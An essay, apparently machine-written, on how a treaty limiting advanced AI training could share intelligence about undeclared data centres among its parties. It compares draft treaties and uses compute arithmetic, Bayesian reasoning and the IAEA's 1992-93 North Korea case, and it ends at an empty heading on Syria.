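# Sharing Intelligence about Hazardous AI Development among Treaty Parties

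## What intelligence an AI treaty would need and why sharing it is disputed

A treaty limiting the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to detect violations. A common proposal is to have an international organisation, the treaty body, receive information and check whether states comply. Much of that information would come from the treaty's parties, the states that have joined it. It is harder to decide whether the treaty body should then share what it learns with the other parties.

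Suppose a treaty obliges every party to declare its large AI data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI systems. In infrared satellite images of country B, analysts in country A find a plain industrial building that gives off far more heat than a warehouse should. Trade records show that several thousand AI chips entered the same region over the past year, more than B's declared sites there could use. B has declared no data centre at that address. A sends the images and trade figures to the treaty body.

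Suppose party A has images of a building in party B that suggest hazardous AI development. Sharing this intelligence could help A investigate. B could explain the building, the country that makes the chips could look up who bought them, and a third country with good satellites could check whether A has read the images correctly. But B could also empty the building, and a party that regrets joining the treaty might use the news as a reason to stop complying. A rule that A must tell all parties would inform every one of these countries, including B.

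A has supplied a tip, which is intelligence suggesting that a particular actor, the suspect, is carrying out hazardous AI activity. Hazardous AI activity is any AI training, research or chip use that the treaty prohibits or requires states to declare. We can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much the tip proves.

AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations. Developers use thousands of them together in a training run, which produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting it to fit data. The amount of calculation is a rough proxy for how risky the finished model may be, so many proposals set a computing threshold and forbid any run above it or require a license. Calculation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues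 (2024) estimated that training the most powerful systems of that year took roughly 10^25 FLOP. That figure serves here as an illustration, and a treaty written today would probably set a different one.

Suppose B's building holds 5,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but running at 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together they perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second, and reach 10^25 operations in five million seconds, or about 58 days. So the site is big enough to matter, and a treaty body that took two months to decide whom to tell could find the run already finished.

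But the same chips could instead spend those 58 days answering customers' questions with an existing model, which the treaty might well allow. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a verifier would struggle to classify what chips are doing from measures such as power consumption alone, at least when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead. So although A's tip is decent evidence of an undeclared site, it is only weak evidence of a prohibited training run.

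### What each kind of source can reveal

Each government first declares where its data centres are and how many chips each one holds. It might also keep a register of what the chips have been doing, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. If outsiders can confirm the register, the operator can show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A cheating state will leave its secret site off the list, but declarations are still indispensable because a building that gives off a lot of heat is suspicious only if it is missing from that list.

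Inspectors on site can count chips, install cameras to make sure that declared chips stay put, interview staff, and read documents or even code. But according to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to find out from a visit whether a site like B's building has carried out an unauthorised training run. Inspectors also need an address and the host's permission. Treaties in other fields deal with undeclared sites through challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that a party requests or the treaty body's own analysis prompts. A tip like A's is the kind of evidence that would prompt one.

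National technical means are a state's own tools of remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals interception, which it can use without the monitored state's permission. Infrared imaging is promising because large clusters of chips produce a lot of heat, and a good estimate of the electricity reaching a site can be converted into a rough estimate of the calculations it can perform. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy figures may reveal only large violations. They also mention that a state might get data on another country's power grid through espionage. This matters for sharing because a state may be willing to tell others that a building draws 10 megawatts but very reluctant to reveal how it found out. Intelligence services call the people and techniques they are protecting in such cases "sources and methods".

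(Wasil and colleagues use "national technical means" more loosely, for anything a state can do without the suspect's consent, including work with customs records, bank data and whistleblowers. The narrower sense keeps apart sources that raise quite different problems once somebody proposes to share them.)

Governments keep customs and financial records as part of ordinary administration. A surge of chip imports into a region whose declared sites don't need them is a warning sign, and so is an unusual purchase that a bank flags. These records tend to be spread across several countries, since the chips may come from one, pass through another and end up in a third.

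Open sources are those anyone can consult. They include commercial satellite images, which can now show objects smaller than a metre. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a private group that used such images to find signs of new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Open-source evidence is probably the easiest kind to share, because a sceptical party can buy the same image and check it, and sharing it reveals no secret techniques.

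Intelligence can also come from whistleblowers, including employees, contractors and people who live near a site. Insiders can reveal things that satellites can't detect, such as what a model is for or whether a team is pursuing a banned line of research. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could check a wide range of claims about models, development practices and chip production. Governments can encourage people to come forward by offering rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016 over its misuse of customer funds, and the three whistleblowers later received $83 million. An AI whistleblower in a hostile country would face much greater risks. If only twelve people knew about a project, even an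 accurate summary of the tip could be enough to identify its source.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret buildings should be the main effort. They would rather track AI chips, because covert data centres may be difficult to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, so several clusters of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. If Scher and Thiergart are right, the typical tip will look less like A's satellite image and more like a discrepancy in the records, such as 3,000 chips that left a factory but appear in nobody's declaration. No single state is likely to hold all the records needed to spot or explain such a discrepancy.

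### Reporting, sharing and publication

Information about B's building can move in several ways, and arguments about secrecy often run them together.

*Reporting* is the flow of information from a state to the treaty body, as when A sends in its images. *Sharing*, the subject here, is the flow from the treaty body to the parties, and *publication* is the flow from the treaty body to the public. Someone could consistently want states to report everything, the treaty body to share some of it, and the public to hear nothing until an inspection was over.

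The flows affect one another. If A expects the treaty body to forward its images to B, A may send a vaguer version or nothing at all. Intelligence services handle this through originator control, also called the third-party rule, which bars a recipient from passing material on without the supplier's consent. A treaty body that accepted this rule would receive more intelligence but have less freedom to share it. The risk of publication also discourages sharing, since information that has reached dozens of governments may soon appear in the newspapers.

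Sharing also involves several choices. The treaty body could tell the parties only that it has received a tip about someone, or it could name B, give the coordinates, or circulate the images themselves. It could tell all parties or only those with a satellite in the right place, and it could do so on the day the tip arrives or after inspectors have returned. A disclosure rule settles in advance who learns what, when, and on whose authority.

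People who favour a rule of wide sharing argue that other parties can check a tip against their own information and act together if it holds up, and that states are unlikely to rely on a treaty whose warnings they never see. Opponents object that B, or an ally of B's, may learn of the tip and move the chips before inspectors arrive. A tip about a banned training method may also reveal enough of the method for a reader to copy it. And a party that learns of B's run may decide that it must not fall behind and start its own, which is called a reactive violation. Keeping tips secret carries risks too, because whoever controls disclosure can favour allies or withhold inconvenient findings. How much each of these concerns matters depends a good deal on the tip. For example, a thermal image of a suspected data centre would not reveal a training method, but it might well prompt a reactive violation.

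### The political situation in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits the training of advanced AI, and no international organisation is responsible for receiving tips about it. Researchers have drafted agreements that would create such an organisation, but governments have so far only held a bilateral dialogue and made some voluntary promises.

The United States and China held their first talks on AI in September, within their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House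 calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not imply that the talks cover only machines smarter than people.

The incident channel would be of little use for sharing intelligence about B's building. It connects two governments directly, with no treaty body in between. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. A state that had caught the other hiding a data centre could presumably use the same channel to complain, but no publicly known rule requires it to, or gives any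 other country a right to be told. As Gilad Abiri notes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), notification also happens only after something has gone wrong, whereas a treaty body would want to hear about B's chips before the 58 days were up.

Even for incidents, the two governments had published very little by mid-November about who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable, or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hold back even those. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, includes among the issues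 the November round should cover which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A disclosure rule for dozens of states would have to answer the same questions. Abiri, writing on 24 November, still described the round as due that month.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed in late September, is a domestic agreement. It calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the deal as telling the companies to police themselves. The audits could eventually produce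 records that a treaty body would want to see, but the accord binds no states, so it gives foreign governments no claim to them.

Prospects for a wider arrangement look poor in the short run, mainly because the two leading AI powers want different things. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance and says it is also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026), while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China remained a source of friction throughout,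 and a treaty body would need both countries to be open about chip sales. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the two presidents to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

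## How draft AI agreements would pass intelligence on

Draft AI treaties differ on who should be told about a building like B's. Under a 2023 proposal, governments would tell one another directly. In September 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty under which an international agency would keep most of what it learns confidential. MIRI's technical governance team published a revised version that November, under which the treaty body would pass everything it learns to the United States and China.

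All three texts prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure used for B's building so far. The 5,000 chips would reach this lower limit in about six days instead of 58.

### Governments telling one another

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the simplest arrangement. The parties promise to negotiate a treaty body in good faith, but the draft does not yet create one. In the meantime, they agree to share information "in good faith" about the monitoring of AI capabilities and development, and to declare large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities". They also set up a hotline between national leaders. Each party must report evidence of dangerous AI development and suspected noncompliance, and AI companies must do the same through a separate channel.

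A would therefore have to report B's building, but the article that creates this duty does not specify a recipient. Under another article, reports about suspicious individuals and groups go to the United Nations Security Council. That article also includes a duty to regulate AI at home, so Miotti probably meant companies and private groups more than governments. If it did cover B, the council's fifteen member governments would receive the tip, including the five permanent members, who can veto resolutions. The United States and China are permanent members, so either would receive a tip about itself.

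Miotti's text has no confidentiality clause and no rule on when the suspected state finds out. A state could comply by telephoning the suspect's president. Disputes go to consultation between the governments concerned, including the suspect's. This is reasonable for a misunderstanding, but it offers little to a state that thinks the suspect is cheating on purpose.

### The September 2025 treaty

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking, with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The draft would require parties to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips that each perform about 10^15 operations a second. The chips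 in B's building run at the same speed, and their total capacity is about 300 times the threshold.

The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose Information Consolidation division would receive intelligence from parties and whistleblowers. If A sends its images there, the division's staff would be the first outsiders to see them. The staff must take precautions to protect state secrets, but they come from the signatory countries, so some may be citizens of B or its allies.

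The tip then goes to the executive council. Under *Article III* of the September treaty, the council's 15 members are the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. The council can ask any country for more information, propose a challenge inspection, or drop the matter. Asking for more information spreads the tip a little further, since a chip-making country asked about sales to B's region can guess why.

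An inspection needs a majority of the council, or eight votes, under *Article X* of the same treaty. (*Article III* refers only to "a majority" and sets the quorum at two-thirds, so a government that wanted a quick inspection might argue that six votes out of ten were enough.) B learns officially when the council calls the inspection. Afterwards, the inspectors give the council only information relevant to the treaty.

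Most parties hear about B last, if at all. The Conference of the Parties, where every state has a vote, considers compliance matters that the council reports to it. But the treaty sets no deadline for those reports, and a tip that the council decided not to pursue might never reach the conference.

The September treaty has one explicit rule about informing all parties, but it doesn't cover B's building. Parties must report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they begin. The treaty body keeps these reports confidential unless it concludes that a declared run breaks the treaty, and then it must give all parties "sufficient information to determine whether a violation occurred". A verdict alone wouldn't meet this standard, because the other states must be able to judge the evidence for themselves.

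B declared nothing, though. Read literally, the treaty guarantees that every party will hear about a company that declared its run and then broke a rule, but not about a state that hid a whole data centre. I doubt anyone intended this. Article V mentions "information sharing with Parties under Article X", but Article X has no rule for sharing with the parties at large, so the drafters seem to have meant to write one and didn't.

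A further clause lets the head of the treaty body give detailed information to the parties or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This may not fill the gap, because the clause belongs to an article about testing AI models that developers have declared. The November agreement has the same clause, and MIRI's short *Summary* of that agreement, from May 2026, treats it as a rule about test results.

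### The November 2025 agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps much of the earlier wording but shifts power to an executive council. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may add others. It acts by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the treaty body, now called the Coalition Technical Body.

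Under the main disclosure rule, in paragraph 4 of Article X, the treaty body gives the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including declarations, chip registers, monitoring data and inspection results. It "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". The two states also run their own verification efforts, which build on their intelligence services.

The rule on declared training runs changed accordingly. The treaty body shares the reports with the US and Chinese governments instead of keeping them confidential. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve in writing before any run above 10^22 FLOP can start. The two governments would therefore know about every medium-sized training run in every member country.

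Suppose first that A and B are both ordinary members. A sends its images to the treaty body, which passes them to the two governments, presumably within hours, although the text sets no deadline. Each government can check the images against its own satellite data. If they agree, they call an inspection. They may also invite selected other parties to their discussions and share the sensitive information those parties need to take part. This would be the obvious way to bring in the country that makes the chips.

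The remaining parties have no right to be told anything. Even A has only a weak claim to learn what happened. It would know that an inspection was coming, because the requesting party must approve the inspectors, but the inspectors report to the council. If A had raised a formal dispute, the council would have to give it "appropriate information", but the council would decide what was appropriate.

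In a separate post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI points out that smaller countries have less intelligence infrastructure and would find monitoring costs harder to bear. The November text promises the least to these countries, which would gain the most from shared intelligence. In the same post, MIRI expects intelligence sharing among members to help expose projects in non-member countries, but both drafts only encourage members to cooperate on this.

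Paragraph 4 also fits badly with the agreement's provisions on prohibited research, which a tip may contain, and on whistleblowers. The treaty body and the parties may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. But if an engineer at a secret Chinese data centre reports it to the treaty body, the report goes to Beijing, possibly with the engineer's name. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule on identities overrides the general rule on sharing, and MIRI's summary lists hiding the identity of anonymous sources among the treaty body's duties. But the agreement itself doesn't specify which rule takes precedence.

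Originator control has a similar problem. In their notes on monitoring research, Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty body could borrow it from existing intelligence partnerships. But a Japanese intelligence service could not give the treaty body an intercepted message on condition that China never saw it, because under paragraph 4 the treaty body could not keep that promise. Japan would have to keep the message to itself or share it privately with the United States.

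MIRI doesn't seem to have changed its position since. In the May 2026 summary, the council still consists of the United States and China and acts unanimously. The summary calls the treaty body a "neutral information consolidator" and doesn't mention unfiltered sharing, but it condenses more than fifty pages into a few, so the omission probably means little. The September treaty, with its majority vote, also remains online, so anyone looking for a model to copy can find both voting rules.

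### When the suspect finds out

In both MIRI drafts, the timetable for telling B is the same and depends on whether A raises a dispute or asks for a challenge inspection.

A begins a dispute by sending its concern to B, the council and the head of the treaty body at the same time. B must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The draft adapts this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification, and suggests that even five may be too many.

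This is sensible if A might be wrong. Scher and colleagues mention that aluminium smelters and desalination plants can draw as much electricity as a large data centre, and a government can quickly resolve the suspicion by showing that the site is a smelter. But if the suspicion is correct, A has revealed which building it suspects, and B can empty it.

A challenge inspection gives B less warning, since it must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's call. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may inspect any people and vehicles that leave. The September treaty also allows the treaty body's own officials to do this. It isn't obvious how foreign officials would reach the site before B had let anyone in, unless some were already in the country. Their searches could make it hard to drive away with thousands of chips, but wouldn't stop anyone from wiping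 disks or sending out a finished model over a cable.

B will probably also discover who complained, since both A and B have to approve the inspection team. The treaty body keeps lists of pre-approved inspectors, which might conceal A's role. When the treaty body's own analysis prompts the inspection, there is no complaining state to conceal. Neither draft requires A to send a dispute notice before it asks for an inspection, so A should skip the notice if it suspects deliberate cheating.

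These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but B's chips are fast. The table shows how far they could get towards the limit of 10^24 FLOP if B started a training run as soon as it learned of A's suspicion. The table's slower speed, 2 × 10^18 operations a second, is the one assumed for the building so far. The faster speed, 5 × 10^18, follows from the estimates of Scher and colleagues, who assume less precise arithmetic and slightly better use of the chips.

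| What B must do by then | Time since B learned | Share of limit, slower speed | Share of limit, faster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit inspectors | 24 hours | 17% | 43% |
| Acknowledge a dispute notice | 36 hours | 26% | 65% |
| Provide clarification | 5 days | 86% | 216% |

If each run stopped just past the limit, B could finish two prohibited runs at the faster speed and be about a sixth of the way through a third run by the time its explanation was due. At the slower speed, it would have nearly finished one. B would be unlikely to wait for A's notice before starting, so these figures understate how far it would get.

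Even 24 hours is long enough to break some of the rules. Both drafts forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement, and B's chips would exceed that limit in about 14 hours at the slower speed. A later inspection could expose the violation but would be too late to prevent it.

### When the suspect sits on the council

So far B has been a state with no seat on the council. Suppose instead that B is China.

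Under the September treaty, China and the other four permanent members of the Security Council always have seats on the treaty's council. *Article III* doesn't require a suspected party to withdraw while the council considers the evidence, so China would see what A had submitted. But China would have only one of fifteen votes, and could block an inspection only if seven other members also withheld their support.

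China would gain time. One clause has the council seek consensus on matters of substance for 24 hours before it votes. It appears among the rules for changing technical definitions, so it may not apply to inspections. If it does, China could have a day's notice while the council debates and another day before it has to admit inspectors, and the right to search departing vehicles begins only on the second day. A could keep watching by satellite throughout.

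The November agreement gives the suspected country a much greater advantage. China would receive the tip automatically under paragraph 4. Because the council acts by consensus, China could then block both the inspection and any finding that a violation had occurred. The United States could do the same for a site in Nevada.

I expect this to change what governments submit. If American intelligence found a hidden Chinese cluster, Washington would be very unlikely to tell the treaty body, since a copy would go straight to Beijing. No rule in the agreement clearly obliges it to do so. A third country with evidence against China would also do better to approach Washington privately. The treaty body would therefore probably receive much more intelligence about small and mid-sized states than about the United States and China, which, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, do most of the world's frontier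 AI development.

The agreement allows for this by leaving China and the United States to watch each other with their own intelligence services, rather than relying on the council to catch either of them. If China refused an inspection, the refusal would be informative, because a government that really was running a smelter would have good reason to let inspectors in. The Americans would know which building China had declined to open and could respond outside the council, as a last resort with the sabotage or force that the drafts call "protective actions".

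That is a much weaker guarantee than a majority vote, but the United States and China might not sign anything stronger. Scher and colleagues expect militarily and economically powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their security interests, and it seems unlikely that either government would let thirteen or fourteen others vote inspectors into one of its military sites. The September treaty has the better inspection rule, but the two powers might never ratify it.

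### Why the authors rely on national intelligence

Neither draft gives the treaty body spies or satellites of its own. The stated reasons are that an international organisation with enough intelligence capability to reassure everyone would be unprecedented, and that it is unnecessary. A government that believes superintelligence could kill its citizens already has strong reason to look for secret projects. The drafts therefore leave the search to governments and protect their ability to carry it out. Parties may not interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately conceal things from them.

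Confidentiality is important because the treaty body relies on governments for intelligence, as the notes to the September treaty acknowledge. Intelligence services won't send it anything useful unless they believe it poses minimal risk to their methods. The notes to the November agreement repeat this beside the rule that sends everything to two foreign governments. I don't see how most of the world's intelligence services could believe it under that rule.

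Scher and colleagues argue for independent American and Chinese verification because they expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. A clean report from an international office wouldn't reassure either one. Both would want to see the underlying data and analyze it themselves, and paragraph 4 lets them. With direct access to the data, neither has to wonder what the treaty body has told the other. Scher and colleagues also see a benefit in redundancy, since two national efforts and an international one are less likely to miss the same thing.

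The notes to the September draft argue that a central agency would build trust over time as countries worked together in it. But they concede that such an agency needs more trust to begin with, and that states may doubt its independence from its most powerful members. As an alternative, they describe a narrow agreement between the United States and China, which would require both countries to give up less autonomy. The November draft largely develops this alternative and lets other countries join.

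Scher and colleagues think that national intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. B's building has 5,000, which falls in the uncertain range, so a satellite image might need support from sales records or electricity data. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

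AMC Insights (2026), an analysis of past arms control treaties from Uppsala University, reaches a somewhat different conclusion. It notes that earlier treaties left satellites and signals intelligence to states and protected their use. It expects states to do some of the monitoring of AI chips, power and cloud computing too, and recommends that an AI treaty protect this monitoring, as both MIRI drafts do. But it also found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspected each other. It therefore concludes that continuous monitoring of computing should be the main layer of verification, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

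The treaty body could share data from its own instruments more easily than A's images, because doing so would not risk exposing any government's sources and methods. But B's building has no such instruments, because permanent cameras and sensors go only into facilities that a state has declared. For an undeclared facility, the treaty body has to wait for a government or a whistleblower to send information.

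## What sharing achieves: detection, corroboration and joint action

Suppose A's images of B's building have reached the treaty body. Passing them on could bring four benefits. Inspectors would know where to look, governments could combine pieces of evidence that prove little separately, compliant parties would have some reason to believe the treaty works, and it would be easier to win votes for action against B. These benefits require different amounts of sharing. An inspector mainly needs an address, whereas a government about to vote for sanctions will want to see the evidence.

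### Directing inspectors

Say B has 2,000 industrial buildings that draw enough electricity to run a large chip cluster, and the treaty body can inspect 20 of them a year. Picking at random, it would have a 1 per cent chance of visiting the right one in any year. With A's coordinates, it could go there first.

In *International Verification and Intelligence*, James Acton (2014) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, describes a division of labour between national intelligence agencies and international inspectorates. He argues that the agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of a secret programme. But inspectorates can investigate on site, because states regard them as legitimate, and they can disprove an allegation as well as confirm it. Arms control agreements generally allow national agencies to pass intelligence to inspectorates. This practice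 remains controversial, although it has become more common, notably in the investigation of Iran's nuclear programme. Acton accepts that it creates risks for both sides but considers it critical to effective verification.

A could hardly send its own officials into B's building, and if it publicly accused B without an inspection, many governments would attribute the accusation to rivalry. If the building were an aluminium smelter, inspectors from the treaty body could confirm that in an afternoon.

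This is a strong argument for reporting tips to the treaty body, but a weak one for sharing them with the parties. The inspection team needs A's tip, but the other governments could wait for the result of the inspection.

### Combining partial evidence

Other governments matter more when A's tip is too weak to act on. Imagine 1,000 buildings like B's, of which 50, or 5 per cent, conceal a violation. Suppose A's satellites produce tips on 60 per cent of the violating buildings and 10 per cent of the innocent ones, so a tip is six times as likely when there is a violation. A would then report 30 violating buildings and 95 innocent ones, so the chance that a reported building conceals a violation is 30 in 125, or 24 per cent.

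Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. It multiplies the odds before the tip by how many times more likely the tip is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Here that number is 6, so odds of 1 to 19 become 6 to 19, or 24 per cent.

Suppose that country C, which makes AI chips, finds that a trading company with no data centre of its own bought several thousand chips for delivery near B's building. If this second tip is as reliable as the first and independent of it, the odds of a violation rise to 36 to 19, or about 65 per cent, whereas either tip alone would leave a violation less likely than not.

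| Evidence about a building | Violating buildings that fit | Innocent buildings that fit | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| A's tip | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| A's tip and an independent tip from C | 18 | 9.5 | 65% |
| A's tip, but C checks and finds nothing | 12 | 85.5 | 12% |
| Two tips from one hidden source | 30 | 95 | 24% |

C's check is useful even if it finds nothing, because it halves the suspicion and might spare B an inspection. But C may not know that its sales records matter until somebody asks about that part of B. The treaty body could collect every country's sales records in advance and search them itself. Otherwise, it would have to ask C. It could ask C to list all large deliveries to the province, and that request would reveal much less than A's images would.

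The last row of the table shows circular reporting, in which one source reaches the treaty body by two routes and looks like two sources. An engineer who has left B might tell the same story to the intelligence services of A and C. Each service hides the engineer's identity, so the treaty body receives two tips that seem to corroborate each other. The second tip adds no evidence, because the engineer would have repeated the story whether or not it was true. The treaty body's estimate should stay at 24 per cent, but it would rise to 65 per cent if the body didn't notice that both tips came from the same person.

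Sources can also partly overlap. Two services might study different images but rely on the same mistaken estimate of how much heat a smelter gives off. If, once A's tip was known, C's tip were only twice as likely with a violation as without one, the chance of a violation would rise to about 39 per cent.

Wide sharing can cause circular reporting. If the treaty body sends A's tip to every party, analysts in C may work it into their assessment of B and send that back a month later as fresh evidence. To avoid this, the treaty body could ask C what it knows before showing it A's tip. It could also ask A and C, in confidence, whether they rely on a human source and roughly where that person worked. Neither would answer unless it trusted the treaty body to keep the reply secret.

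### Reassuring the parties that comply

A party that gives up dangerous AI research loses out if its rivals carry on in secret. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) examine how international organisations handle confidential information about rule-breaking. They explain in the introduction that states which cheat undetected can exploit those that comply, and that this prospect may discourage states from cooperating at all.

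Sharing can reassure parties even when there is no bad news to share. Suppose everyone knows that the treaty body announces every tip it receives. If it has announced nothing about a building, that building is one of the 20 violating or 855 innocent ones that produced no tip, so the chance of a violation is about 2 per cent. If the treaty body never announces anything, parties learn nothing from its silence, and the chance stays at 5 per cent.

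However, the treaty body would make about three announcements about innocent buildings for every one about a real violation, and each of those three could frighten somebody into a reactive violation. It could instead announce only tips that a second, independent source had confirmed. It would then name 18 violating buildings and nine or ten innocent ones, but say nothing about the other 32 of the 50 violations. Silence would still be somewhat reassuring, because a building that was not named would have about a 3 per cent chance of being in violation.

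An inspection would distinguish between the buildings better than a second tip would, so there is a good case for telling all parties the result of every inspection, including those that clear the suspect. The parties can be reassured without seeing A's images if they believe the treaty body would tell them when something was wrong. A rule requiring this is more convincing than a promise from the body's director.

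### Building support for enforcement

If the inspectors find a prohibited training run, or B refuses to let them in, other governments must decide what to do. They may have to give up trade with B or risk a conflict. Under the September 2025 draft treaty, even the earlier decision to inspect requires eight votes on a council of fifteen.

A may need the votes of governments it doesn't trust with secrets. In a draft of their book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson give the example of American officials who want the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, to act against a country. The officials might be willing to show raw intelligence to Britain and Australia, but they would also need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia on the agency's Board of Governors.

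A could share only its conclusion and leave out the sensitive details, a practice intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. The missing details are often the ones others need to check the claim or look for more evidence. And the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome, so a government that hears only a conclusion may reasonably suspect manipulation. Ghana would have little reason to accept A's word about B, particularly if A and B were rivals.

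A treaty body could examine the details in private and then give its own verdict. This works only if governments consider the body competent and fairly neutral, and a record of rejecting bad tips would help. The body can also use a tip to gather new evidence. If A's images lead inspectors to the building, the inspectors can share their own photographs of the chips with every party, and A's images can stay secret.

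### North Korea, 1992–93

The IAEA was in a similar position in 1992. North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. That May, North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and waste that North Korea had declared, and the two did not match. This implied that there was other plutonium and other waste that it had not declared. In a briefing to the United Nations Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's director general, Hans Blix, compared the two to gloves from different pairs. The samples suggested several operations instead of one, but inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, or where the missing waste was.

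The agency therefore took an interest in information about sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, supplied by a government that Blix called only "a third party". In September 1992 North Korea let two officials visit a pair of sites. They concluded that one was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other they saw a one-storey building containing military equipment. But satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, whose layout suggested waste storage.

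More pictures, taken that autumn, showed workers covering another site with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees. IAEA staff recognised the layout because it closely resembled that of a waste site they knew at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by a US national laboratory, a former agency official recalls that this comparison let staff identify the North Korean sites. The agency added its own samples and its experience in Iraq to the supplier's pictures.

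On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection, the nuclear counterpart of a challenge inspection, at both sites. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea had already objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency's team replied that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration and that, given that doubt, it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. An AI treaty body could answer similarly if it had first found from its own records that B could not account for 3,000 chips. If it had only A's images, B could more easily dismiss the inquiry as A's idea.

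Later that month Blix's staff showed the pictures to the governments on the board in a session closed to the public. The former official says the board had never received such a presentation before, and that it was enough to win support for the inspection. On 25 February the board adopted a resolution, without a vote, calling on North Korea to open the sites.

North Korea still refused. On 12 March it announced it would leave the treaty, citing what it called American nuclear threats and the partiality of the agency's staff. On 1 April the board found the country in non-compliance and reported this to all the agency's members and the Security Council. North Korea never gave inspectors access to either site, according to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023).

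Sharing helped identify the sites and unite the board, but it didn't get anyone inside. The shared pictures are hard to blame for North Korea's announcement, since the samples alone would probably have led to the same dispute. But the use of foreign intelligence made it easier for North Korea to claim that the agency had joined a plot against it.

The agency also had time that an AI treaty body might lack. Blix estimated that every kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is hard to hide and harder to move. Five months passed between the September visits and the formal request for an inspection, whereas B's chips could complete a prohibited training run in about six days.

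### Syria, 2007–08

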